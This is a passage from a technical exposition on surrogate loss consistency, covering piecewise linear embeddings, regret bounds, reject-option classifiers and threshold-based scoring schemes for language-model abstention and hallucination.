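| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
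| 0.6 to 1 | 1.683 | 0 | 1.683 | 1.178 |

At the knots, the surrogate equals a sum of threshold losses weighted by the segment lengths, 1.639, 0.863 and 1.683. Crossing the segment for threshold c, of length w, from left to right lowers the surrogate loss for a positive outcome by (1−c)w and raises it for a negative outcome by cw. These amounts are the threshold losses for a missed positive and a false alarm at c, multiplied by w.

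For a sick patient, a score at the knot −0.863 is a missed positive at the thresholds 0.4 and 0.6, and the loss is 0.6 × 0.863 + 0.4 × 1.683 = 1.191. For a healthy patient, the same score is a false alarm at the threshold 0.2, and the loss is 0.2 × 1.639 = 0.328.

A score between two knots corresponds to choosing at random between two actions. For example, a score a quarter of the way along the segment for the threshold 0.2 has the same loss, on average, as acting at that threshold with probability 1/4. Choosing at random can't do better on average than always taking the better of the two actions, which again shows that the knots are the only scores one needs.

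For slopes of other sizes a and b, the weight is (a+b) times the length of the segment. The hinge loss has two slopes of size 1 and a segment of length 2, so its weight is 4. The 0-1 loss has a weight of 2. This matches the losses at scores of −1 and +1, where the hinge loss is exactly twice the 0-1 loss.

The tangent construction weights the thresholds unequally, whereas the K-threshold target loss gives each one the same weight, 2/K. The best interval is the same under both weightings, but the difference matters when the model is too simple to place every case correctly. Errors at 0.2 and 0.6 then count nearly twice as much in the tangent surrogate as errors of the same size at 0.4.

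The uneven weights come from the log loss, which has weight 1/[t(1−t)] at threshold t. Taking tangents divides that weight among the chosen thresholds. For example, three quarters of the weight at 0.25 goes to 0.2 and one quarter to 0.4, because 0.25 is three times as close to 0.2. Below the lowest threshold and above the highest, part of the weight goes to the nearest chosen threshold and the rest disappears, so 0.2 gets only a quarter of the weight at 0.05. The total weight is therefore finite, about 4.2.

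As the thresholds become dense, the weights approach those of the log loss. With thresholds at every whole percentage from 1% to 99%, the segments for 0.5 and 0.2 have lengths of 0.0400 and 0.0625. Dividing these by the 0.01 spacing gives 4.00 and 6.25, which match the log loss's weights to two decimal places. The match is still poor at the lowest threshold, 1% (140 against 101), because this threshold also includes some of the weight from below it.

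The target loss with the same evenly spaced thresholds approaches the Brier score instead, so Kimes and colleagues train with a loss close to the log loss and evaluate with one close to the Brier score. With a restricted model, the fit that minimises one may not minimise the other.

### Every piecewise linear loss embeds a discrete loss

The worked example turned a piecewise linear loss with four knots into a loss on four possible reports. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2024), in *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, prove that this is always possible, in both directions. A discrete loss is one with finitely many possible reports, such as two labels or four risk groups. A surrogate embeds a discrete loss if one can assign each report its own score so that:

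1. the surrogate at that score equals the discrete loss of the report, for every outcome;
2. the score minimises the expected surrogate loss for exactly those probabilities at which the report minimises the expected discrete loss.

One may leave out redundant reports, as long as, at each probability, one of the remaining reports is still best. For example, the hinge loss embeds twice the 0-1 loss, with the two labels at −1 and +1. The theorem is that every piecewise linear convex loss embeds some discrete loss, and every discrete loss has a piecewise linear convex loss that embeds it.

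For two outcomes, the minimum-risk curve, which plots the lowest achievable expected loss against η, shows why. The expected loss of a fixed score f, ηφ₁(f) + (1−η)φ₀(f), is a straight line in η that runs from φ₀(f) at η = 0 to φ₁(f) at η = 1. Each score gives one such line, and the curve follows whichever line is lowest at each η. If the loss is piecewise linear, at every η some knot has the lowest expected loss, so the curve needs only the finitely many lines that belong to knots. A discrete loss has only finitely many lines. Both kinds of loss therefore have a concave minimum-risk curve made of straight pieces.

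Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that a surrogate embeds a discrete loss exactly when their minimum-risk curves are the same. For two outcomes, this holds because extending each straight piece of the curve to η = 0 and η = 1 gives the losses of one report for a negative and a positive outcome. If the curves match, both losses must have a report with those two values, and it is best over the same interval of probabilities. The hinge loss has the curve 2 min(η, 1−η), which is twice as high as that of the 0-1 loss. The curve of the logistic loss is the entropy h(η), which has no straight pieces, so the logistic loss embeds no discrete loss. It is still consistent for every set of thresholds, so a surrogate can be consistent without embedding a discrete loss.

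Replacing the logistic loss with its tangents amounts to replacing the entropy curve with chords that join its points at 0, the chosen thresholds and 1. For example, the surrogate for thresholds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has a minimum-risk curve made of straight segments, with heights 0.500, 0.673 and 0.673 at the thresholds and 0 at both ends. The entropy has the same heights at those five points.

This suggests a way to build a surrogate from a discrete loss. The heights of the discrete loss's minimum-risk curve at the thresholds replace h(c) as the intercepts, and the slopes stay the same. This assumes that a perfect report has zero loss. For the target loss of Kimes and colleagues with thresholds at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the heights are 0.240, 0.347 and 0.320. The knots are then at −1.2, −0.533, 0.133 and 0.8, and every segment has length 2/3, which is the weight 2/K of each threshold in the target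 loss. At the knots, the losses for a sick patient are 1.20, 0.67, 0.27 and 0, the same as in the target loss. Someone who cares about the three thresholds equally can therefore train with this surrogate to avoid the uneven weights that come from the logistic loss.

*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses* applies the same idea to general tables of costs.

*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) builds its surrogate from the minimum-risk curve and makes it linear between the points that represent reports. It also shows that a surrogate can be consistent when the model may give every case its own score but inconsistent within a restricted class of models.

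Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that an embedding by a piecewise linear loss always comes with a link that makes it consistent, although the cut-offs between knots still have to be chosen carefully. The straight segments are essential. Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, give an example of a loss with a kink but no straight segments beside it, (1−z)² + |z|, where z is the margin. Its best score is 0 whenever η lies between 1/4 and 3/4, but no cut-off on the score reliably separates that interval from the one above it. Above 3/4, the best score is 2η − 3/2, which is only 0.02 for a patient at 76% and approaches 0 as η approaches 3/4, so any cut-off above 0 would put some patients in the wrong interval. A cut-off at exactly 0 also fails, because a patient at 50% with a fitted score of 0.001 would land in the top interval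 even though the expected loss is almost the lowest possible.

A piecewise linear loss avoids this because a segment separates each best score from the next. Removing the kink by making the loss differentiable also helps. Khurana and colleagues prove that for a differentiable convex loss on a single score, whose minimum for each outcome is attained on a bounded set of scores, it is enough for every best score to correspond to a best report.

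With more than two classes, the thresholds become boundaries between regions of probabilities, and the embedding theorem still holds, though the surrogate usually needs several scores. A single score is enough only when the regions line up in order, as they can when the classes are grades of severity. The theorem can also show what a loss estimates when the loss is inconsistent for its intended task. Restricting the loss to a finite set of points that always includes a minimizer of the expected loss gives a discrete problem for which the loss is consistent. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) uses this result to study a loss for predicting many labels together, in a setting where the learner may abstain. The theorem also disproves a conjecture about top-k classification, in which the learner names k classes and is correct if the true class is among them. Several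 piecewise linear losses for this task had proved inconsistent, and Yang and Koyejo conjectured in *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* (2019) that no convex piecewise linear loss could be consistent. But top-k classification has finitely many possible reports, so some convex piecewise linear loss embeds it and is therefore consistent.

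## From a small excess loss to a good decision

Training on a finite sample never quite reaches the lowest possible expected loss. So even if the best score leads to the best decision, we also need to know how bad the decisions can be when the score is only nearly the best. The surrogate regret is the expected surrogate loss minus its minimum, and the decision regret is the same quantity for the target loss. A regret bound limits the decision regret by a function of the surrogate regret.

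### Keeping the cut-off away from the knots

Suppose someone trains with the hinge loss, whose best scores are −1 and +1, but gives the positive label only to scores of at least 1, rather than to all scores above 0. Every exact minimiser still gets a correct label. Finocchiaro and colleagues use this example to show that labelling every minimiser correctly does not guarantee consistency.

For a patient with η = 0.9, the expected hinge loss at a score f between −1 and 1 is 1 − 0.8f, so its minimum is 0.2, at f = 1. A fitted score of 0.999 has a surrogate regret of only 0.0008. But this score is below the cut-off, so the patient gets the negative label, which is wrong 90% of the time, while the positive label would be wrong 10% of the time. The decision regret is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 if further training raises the score to 0.9999.

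The same calculation works for a cut-off at any score s between −1 and 1. If η is above 1/2, a wrong label means the score is below s, so the surrogate regret is at least (2η−1)(1−s). The decision regret is 2η−1, which is at most 1/(1−s) times the surrogate regret. If η is below 1/2, the factor is 1/(1+s). In both cases, the decision regret is therefore at most 1/(1−|s|) times the surrogate regret. This factor is 1 for a cut-off at 0 and 10 for a cut-off at 0.9, and it grows without bound as the cut-off approaches the knot.

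Finocchiaro and colleagues call a link separated if there is some distance ε > 0 such that, for every η, any score that leads to a wrong decision is at least ε from every best score. They prove that a piecewise linear surrogate is consistent exactly when its link is separated. The expected loss rises at no less than some minimum rate as the score moves away from the best scores, so any score that leads to a wrong decision has a surrogate regret of at least that rate times ε.

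### Linear bounds for piecewise linear losses

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) proves that every consistent piecewise linear surrogate has a linear bound. This means that the decision regret is at most a constant times the surrogate regret, with the same constant for every population.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any consistent surrogate and any single value of η, some finite constant works. A piecewise linear loss divides the range of η into finitely many intervals, each with its own best score. Within an interval, both regrets of a given score are linear in η, so a bound that holds at both ends also holds in between. The largest of the constants at the finitely many endpoints therefore works for every η.

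They also give a formula for a constant that always works, though it is often larger than necessary. For the hinge loss with its cut-off at 0, the formula gives 2, while the calculation above gives 1. The formula gives a larger value because it combines the slowest rise in expected loss, which occurs at η = 1/2, with the worst possible decision, even though no label is wrong at that η.

Kimes and colleagues derive a constant that bounds the decision regret by a multiple of the surrogate regret when there are several thresholds. The expected loss of their tangent surrogate has slope c−η on the segment for threshold c. If the score is on the wrong side of the cut-off, the surrogate regret is therefore at least |η−c| times the distance from the cut-off to the next knot. Let d be the shortest distance from any cut-off to a knot. The decision regret is then at most 2/d times the surrogate regret,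 where the 2 comes from the scale of the target loss.

For thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, Kimes and colleagues place the cut-offs at the log-odds, which are −1.386, −0.405 and 0.405. The last two are each 0.405 from the knot at 0, so the constant is about 4.9. Moving each cut-off to the middle of its segment would lower the constant to about 4.6.

### Why curved losses give a square root

For margin losses and the 0-1 loss, Bartlett and colleagues find the best possible bound. If the decision regret is θ, the surrogate regret is at least

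- θ for the hinge loss,
- θ² for the squared hinge loss,
- 1 − √(1−θ²) for the exponential loss, which is about θ²/2 when θ is small.

For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, this lower limit is the loss at a score of zero minus the lowest achievable expected loss at η = (1+θ)/2. For the logistic loss it is also about θ²/2. The table inverts these limits to show how far the error rate can exceed its minimum for a given surrogate regret.

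| Loss | Surrogate regret 0.01 | Surrogate regret 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 percentage point | 0.01 points |
| Squared hinge | 10 points | 1 point |
| Exponential | 14 points | 1.4 points |
| Logistic | 14 points | 1.4 points |

Cutting the surrogate regret by a factor of 100 improves the guarantee by the same factor for the hinge loss, but only by a factor of 10 for the others. Bartlett and colleagues prove that some populations and score functions come arbitrarily close to these limits.

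The square root also follows from the threshold formula for proper scoring rules, by an argument in Sharma (2026), *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*. Fix a threshold t, and suppose that the true probability is η = t−h and the forecast is q = t+h. The forecast leads to the wrong action, so the decision regret is |η−t| = h. The regret under a scoring rule is, as before, the integral of |s−η|ω(s) between η and q. If ω is never more than M in this range, the integral is at most

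M(2h)²/2 = 2Mh².

The decision regret is thus at least 1/(2Mh) times the regret under the scoring rule, and this ratio grows without limit as h shrinks. For example, suppose the threshold is 20%, the true risk is 19% and the forecast is 21%. The decision regret is 0.01 and the Brier regret is 0.02² = 0.0004, so the ratio is 25. With a true risk of 19.9% and a forecast of 20.1%, the ratio is 250.

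A piecewise linear loss avoids this because its ω has a point mass at the threshold t and so is not bounded there. Any forecast on the wrong side of t adds the whole mass times |η−t| to the regret, however close it is to t.

If the weight ω is at least m > 0 everywhere, the decision regret at any fixed threshold is at most √(2R/m), where R is the regret under the scoring rule. For the Brier score, m is 2 and the bound is √R.

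Frongillo and Waggoner prove that the square-root rate is unavoidable for a wide class of surrogates. Their result requires the loss to be differentiable, with a slope that does not change too abruptly, and the expected loss to be strongly curved around a score where the best decision changes. The exponential loss is included because it is curved around zero, even though it becomes almost flat at large margins. In the dissertation *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) reports the same rate for smooth margin losses in general.

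A loss with a linear bound does not necessarily need less data. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that surrogate regret typically shrinks like 1/n for smooth losses, where n is the number of training cases, but only like 1/√n for piecewise linear ones. The bound for smooth losses takes the square root of the surrogate regret, so their guarantee also shrinks like 1/√n. An earlier comparison that favoured the hinge loss relied on the implicit assumption that surrogate regret shrinks equally fast for every loss.

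### When few cases lie near the threshold

The worst case for a curved loss arises only when many cases have η very close to the threshold. Mammen and Tsybakov introduced a condition, often called the low-noise condition, that describes populations where such cases are rare. It requires the share of cases with η within a distance u of the threshold to be at most Au^α, for some constants A and α. With α = 0, every population meets the condition. With α = 1, the share shrinks at least in proportion to u, as when η is spread evenly around the threshold. With a very large α, almost no cases have η near the threshold.

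To see how this helps, take the logistic loss with the threshold 1/2 and a surrogate regret of Q. Choose a small distance ε and divide the cases into two groups:

- Cases within ε of the threshold have a decision regret of at most 2ε each, and make up at most Aε^α of the population.
- For each of the other cases, the decision regret is at most 1/ε times the surrogate regret.

The total decision regret is therefore at most 2Aε^(1+α) + Q/ε. With α = 1, choosing ε = Q^(1/3) makes both terms proportional to Q^(2/3), which is smaller than √Q when Q is small. In general, the exponent of Q is (1+α)/(2+α), which rises from 1/2 towards 1 as α grows. If Q is 0.0001, the bound falls from about 0.01 with α = 0 to about 0.002 with α = 1, ignoring constants. Bartlett and colleagues note that this improvement doesn't require knowing α, because neither the loss nor the training method depends on it.

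Kimes and colleagues extend this result to several thresholds. The condition must hold at each of them, so the threshold with the most cases nearby determines the exponent. They conclude that it may be better to target only thresholds with few cases nearby. This advice is useful if you can choose the boundaries of risk groups, but a hospital whose costs imply a threshold of 20% can't move it just because many patients have a risk of about 20%. For piecewise linear losses, the exponent is already 1, whatever α is.

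### Smooth losses with linear bounds

The lower bound of Frongillo and Waggoner requires curvature where the decision changes. A loss can avoid it by being straight there and curved elsewhere. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, build such losses by joining a straight segment between margins of −1 and 1 to smooth tails. With tails from the logistic loss, the formula for a margin z is

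- 2 + 2 log(1 + e^(−1−z)) if z is below −1,
- 1 − z + 2 log 2 if z is between −1 and 1,
- 2 log(1 + e^(1−z)) if z is above 1.

The slopes at −1 and 1 are equal, so this loss has no knots. For a patient with η above 1/2, the expected loss falls at a rate of 2η−1 as the score rises from −1 to 1. A score of zero or below therefore has a surrogate regret of at least 2η−1, which is the decision regret of the wrong label. The constant is 1, as for the hinge loss.

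Unlike the hinge loss, this loss also determines the probability. The slope formula gives an ideal score of log(η/(1−η)) + 1 when η is above 1/2, and log(η/(1−η)) − 1 when it is below. The patient at 30% has an ideal score of −1.85, and a patient at 5% has −3.94. Substituting the ideal scores into the loss gives twice the log loss plus twice the 0-1 loss. The 0-1 loss jumps at a probability of 1/2, and this jump becomes a straight segment of length 2 on the scale of scores. The threshold weight has a point mass at 1/2, so Sharma's argument does not apply.

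Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, had already found a construction for every target loss with finitely many reports. They add the target's minimum-risk curve to that of a smooth loss, such as the log loss. For two outcomes, this adds the target's threshold weights to the smooth loss's weights. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the resulting loss has a straight segment for each threshold and a curved stretch in place of each knot of the piecewise linear surrogate.

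In this construction, each score corresponds to a random mixture of reports, and the link chooses the report with the largest share. Cao and colleagues prove that the surrogate regret is at least the average decision regret of the mixture. With N possible reports, the largest share is at least 1/N, so the decision regret of the chosen report is at most N times the surrogate regret. With two outcomes, a score mixes at most two neighbouring intervals, so the factor is at most 2 for any number of thresholds. Cao and colleagues also show how to recover the probabilities, although earlier researchers had conjectured that no surrogate could have a linear bound and also provide probabilities.

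The main practical difference is that Mohri and Zhong give explicit formulas, whereas Cao and colleagues' general method requires solving a small minimisation problem to evaluate the loss. Mohri and Zhong also report that their multiclass version was 2.6% more accurate than cross-entropy, the multiclass log loss, on a set of images with corrupted labels. This is evidence of robustness to wrong labels but doesn't directly test the regret bound.

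Standard algorithms minimise smooth losses faster, with a remaining error of order 1/T after T steps, compared with 1/√T for losses with knots. It is less clear whether the new losses also need fewer training cases. Bartlett and colleagues prove that surrogate regret can shrink faster than 1/√n, but they assume that the loss is curved throughout, which excludes losses with a straight segment.

### Bounds for restricted models

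All these bounds compare a model with the best function of any kind. If the model is limited to straight lines, its surrogate regret may never approach zero, however much data there is. Zhong's dissertation, which includes work with Mohri and Anqi Mao, develops H-consistency bounds, which compare a model with the best one in its own class, H.

They contain an extra term for each loss, the minimizability gap. This is the lowest expected loss that any single model in the class achieves, minus what one would get by choosing the best model in the class separately for each x. An H-consistency bound has the form

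target excess + target gap ≤ Γ(surrogate excess + surrogate gap),

where each excess is measured from the best model in the class, and Γ is a function such as a constant multiple or a square root.

In the logistic regression example of Błasiok and colleagues, the best linear score has an expected log loss of 0.424, while the true probabilities achieve 0.347. A linear score can take any value at a single x, so the surrogate gap is the difference, about 0.078. Even for a perfectly trained model, the guarantee is therefore based on 0.078 instead of 0, which allows an error rate about 39 percentage points above the minimum. The bound is loose for this model, which makes the best possible decisions at the threshold 1/2 because its score changes sign at x = 0, where either label is equally good.

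When a class can give any single case any score, as here, the excess and the gap add up to the ordinary regret, and the bound only separates the part that better training could remove from the part it could not. The bound differs from an ordinary regret bound when the scores are limited. If a penalty on large weights keeps every score between −1/2 and 1/2, for example, the hinge loss can fall only half as far between a score of 0 and the best available score, so the constant in the linear bound is 2 instead of 1. Zhong derives explicit bounds of this kind for linear models and for neural networks with one hidden layer.

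### One loss for several plausible sets of thresholds

The square-root bound applies to a fixed threshold. If the threshold is uncertain and has a bounded density, the chance that it falls between η and q also shrinks as they get closer. The average decision regret is then of order h², like the regret under the scoring rule, so even a smooth loss can have a linear bound.

Sharma uses this to design a loss for a model that several groups of users will share. Each group has its own density of thresholds, and nobody knows which group's decisions will matter most. Let F(t) be the highest of these densities at threshold t. For a loss with threshold weight ω, the average decision regret of every group is at most

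C × (regret under the loss),

where C is the largest value of F(t)/ω(t). Sharma proves that no smaller multiplier works for every population and model.

Multiplying a loss by 10 would divide C by 10 without changing which model is best, so Sharma fixes the total weight. The weight must also be at least m at every threshold, to keep the rule strictly proper. Under these two constraints, the smallest multiplier comes from the weight

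ω(t) = max(m, F(t)/C),

with C chosen so that the total comes out right. Sharma calls the result the envelope loss.

For example, suppose one group has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1/2, with density 2, and another has thresholds spread evenly from 3/4 to 1, with density 4. Let the total weight be 2, as for the Brier score, and the minimum weight be 1. The Brier score has weight 2 everywhere, so its multiplier is 4/2 = 2. The envelope loss has weight 1.75 from 0 to 1/2, 1 from 1/2 to 3/4, and 3.5 from 3/4 to 1, which lowers the multiplier to 8/7, or about 1.14.

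Sharma's main test has three groups, with average thresholds of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The multiplier is 1.75 for the Brier score, 1.60 for a loss that adds the average of the three densities to the minimum weight, and 1.22 for the envelope loss. Sharma then trained logistic models on 1,500 simulated cases with two features, and repeated this with 20 random samples. In one setting the true log-odds were linear in the features, so the model could represent them. The other setting added a wave and a product term, which the model could not represent. The table shows the average decision regret of the worst-off group, multiplied by 1,000.

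| Training loss | Multiplier | Linear truth | Nonlinear truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | – | 0.268 | 17.695 |
| Brier score | 1.75 | 0.324 | 16.965 |
| Average density | 1.60 | 0.321 | 16.955 |
| Envelope | 1.22 | 0.302 | 16.978 |

The log loss has no multiplier in the table because its total weight is infinite. It had the lowest average regret when the model could represent the truth, but the differences in that column are no larger than the standard errors of about 0.06 to 0.07. When the truth was nonlinear, the other three losses did about 4% better than the log loss and were practically tied. The envelope loss was nominally the worst of the three, even though its multiplier is 30% lower than the Brier score's.

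The guarantee is the product of the multiplier and the regret under the training loss, and changing the loss changes both. It can be well above the actual decision regret, because the multiplier depends only on the threshold where F(t)/ω(t) is largest, and a fitted model may make few of its errors there. With the nonlinear truth, the Brier-trained model had a Brier regret of 0.0253, which gave a bound of 0.0444 on the decision regret for the worst-off group, while the actual decision regret was 0.0170.

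These are small simulations with one type of model, so they don't rule out larger gains elsewhere. Sharma recommends against choosing a training loss by its multiplier alone.

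## Withholding an answer when confidence is too low

A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease can often order another test instead of making a diagnosis. Similarly, a classifier with a reject option can abstain, for a fixed penalty, instead of naming a class. The task then has two thresholds. Researchers now use the same arithmetic to grade and train language models.

### One cost, two thresholds

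Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of d. For a case with conditional probability η of being positive, the expected loss is 1−η for the positive label, η for the negative label and d for abstaining. When d is less than 1/2, the negative label has the smallest expected loss if η is below d, the positive label if η is above 1−d, and abstaining if η is in between. With d = 0.2, the patient at 30% has expected losses of 0.7 for "disease", 0.3 for "no disease" and 0.2 for ordering the test, so the doctor should order the test. With d = 0.35, the doctor should write "no disease". If d were 1/2 or more, abstaining would never help, because choosing a label by tossing a coin has an expected loss of 1/2.

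*Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) also interprets d as the highest probability of error the user will tolerate. The user must know d in advance. In medicine, it would reflect the price of further tests and the harm from delay.

The target loss of Kimes and colleagues takes exactly these values when its thresholds are d and 1−d. Answering "no disease" for a sick patient is a missed positive at both thresholds, so the loss is (1−d) + d = 1. Abstaining is a missed positive only at 1−d, so the loss is d.

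The two kinds of error may also carry different losses. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, assign a loss of 1 to a missed case and θ to a false alarm, which moves the upper threshold to 1−d/θ. If the loss is 0.25 for a false alarm and 0.1 for abstaining, the doctor should abstain at probabilities between 10% and 60%. If the loss for abstaining rises to 0.2, abstaining is no longer worthwhile, because the two thresholds meet at 20%, the ordinary treatment threshold when a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

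### The double hinge

The hinge loss has only one threshold, 1/2, so it can't show when to abstain. Bartlett and Wegkamp add a second slope. For a margin z, their loss is

- 1 − z(1−d)/d if z is below 0,
- 1 − z if z is between 0 and 1,
- 0 if z is above 1.

This double hinge equals the ordinary hinge loss plus (1−2d)/d times max(0, −z), so the extra penalty applies only to scores with the wrong sign. The loss has knots at margins of 0 and 1, and with d = 0.2 its slopes from left to right are −4, −1 and 0. As a function of the score f, the expected loss also has a knot at −1, because negative outcomes use the margin −f.

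| Score | Action | Loss if positive | Loss if negative | Expected loss | At η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative label | 5 | 0 | 5η | 1.5 |
| 0 | Abstain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Positive label | 0 | 5 | 5(1−η) | 3.5 |

The expected losses are five times the expected costs of the three actions, so minimizing either one gives the same decisions. The score −1 is best when 5η < 1, or η < 0.2, and the score 1 is best when η > 0.8. The slopes of the segments give the same thresholds, 1/(4+1) = 0.2 between −1 and 0 and 4/(1+4) = 0.8 between 0 and 1.

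Fitted scores are seldom exactly at a knot, so the classifier abstains whenever the score is between −δ and δ, for some cut-off δ. Any δ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the right decisions in the limit. Yuan and Wegkamp show that the decision regret is at most d/min(δ, 1−δ) times the surrogate regret. This factor is smallest, at 2d, when δ = 1/2, halfway between the knots.

Bartlett and Wegkamp also prove that surrogate regret can shrink faster than the usual 1/√n if the low-noise condition holds at both d and 1−d. With α = 1 and the simplest classes of functions, the part of this regret due to limited data shrinks almost as fast as n^(−2/3).

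### The same decisions from smooth losses

Yuan and Wegkamp show that many smooth losses need no redesign. One fits the model as usual and abstains when the score is between −δ and δ, with δ chosen so that the slope formula gives a probability of d at −δ and 1−d at δ. For a convex margin loss φ, the condition is

φ′(δ) / [φ′(δ) + φ′(−δ)] = d.

If the loss is strictly convex, at most one cut-off δ satisfies the condition. With d = 0.2, the cut-off is log 4, or about 1.39, for the logistic loss, half that for the exponential loss, and 1 − 2d = 0.6 for the squared hinge loss. No cut-off satisfies the condition for the plain hinge loss, but for the double hinge loss the ratio equals d for every δ between 0 and 1.

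Changing d therefore only requires moving the cut-off for a fitted logistic model, but it requires refitting a double hinge, whose slopes depend on d. The double hinge has the advantage of a linear regret bound. With d = 0.2 and a surrogate regret of 0.0001, the decision regret is at most 0.00004 for the double hinge and 0.014 for the logistic loss, although the two surrogate regrets may not shrink equally fast.

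### Penalties for wrong answers from language models

When a language model answers an open question, the binary outcome is whether its answer is right. Let p be the probability that its best answer is right. For a yes-or-no question, p is the larger of η and 1−η, so the reject rule's two thresholds for η become a single threshold for p, and the model should answer only if p is above 1−d.

Most tests of language models in effect set this threshold to zero. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the score. In *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

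They propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1−t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering has a positive expected score when

p − (1−p)t/(1−t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1−t gives p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

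Some school examinations already penalise wrong answers in this way, as do earlier benchmarks for false statements by language models. Stating the threshold in the question is new, as is using such scoring in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. If the threshold is not stated, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others. If it is stated, answering exactly when p is above t is the best policy for every penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this behavioural calibration. One can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

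A single threshold reveals very little about p, since at t = 0.75 a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer. The scheme also treats all errors alike, although a biography with one wrong date is less harmful than an entirely invented one. The paper that proposes the scheme acknowledges this and defends the three categories as a practical improvement on two.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. According to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), that version scores a correct answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, while abstaining always scores t, so the threshold is still t. People face the same choice in Karni's method for eliciting beliefs.

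### Do models follow a stated threshold?

One objection is that the proposal assumes models will act on the threshold. In the *Nature* case study, according to Moon, four frontier models abstained more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models responded even less to penalties. It varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and at a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, including on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which they were usually wrong. Telling them to use their own confidence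 to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low. This raised the average score of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. They conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it.

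These results only partly support that conclusion. Every model still scored below zero, which is the score for never answering. Average confidence and accuracy also differed greatly, with calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. Much of the improvement may come from answering fewer questions. Wang and colleagues also note that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever internal estimate guides its decision to answer.

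The reward for abstaining seems to matter more than the penalty for errors. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying fame. With 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected score above 70% confidence, and 41.8% of the model's answers were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 moves the threshold to 99.4%, but 42.5% of the answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered the share of wrong answers to 28.5%. The model still answered some questions, although the best policy with that reward is never to answer.

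Moon's experiments distinguish whether models are willing to abstain from whether they respond to the threshold t. They used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training, and 1,000 short factual questions, 500 of which were used in the main comparison. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of these questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in t lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

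Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model with fixed beliefs should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, this happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on up to 40% for one version. Moon notes that random variation could cause some of these reversals, and that stating a threshold might change what a model believes.

One possible explanation is that the models can't estimate p, but better estimates would not be enough. Moon showed them their own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about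 3 points.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstains more often when its confidence is lower, even if it isn't given a threshold. It is equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Moon also cites this work's finding that GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of 10%. The instruction seems to move the model's built-in threshold only part of the way towards the stated one.

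### Applying the threshold outside the model, or training it in

One reply to the objection is to let ordinary software apply the threshold. Moon had the model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "yes" into an estimate of p, and the software released the answer only if this estimate was above t. It released 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. On the scale where abstaining earns t, this method scored 0.067 higher than the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75.

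The method depends on suitable calibration questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, it scored 0.071 lower than the instruction and also lower than never answering.

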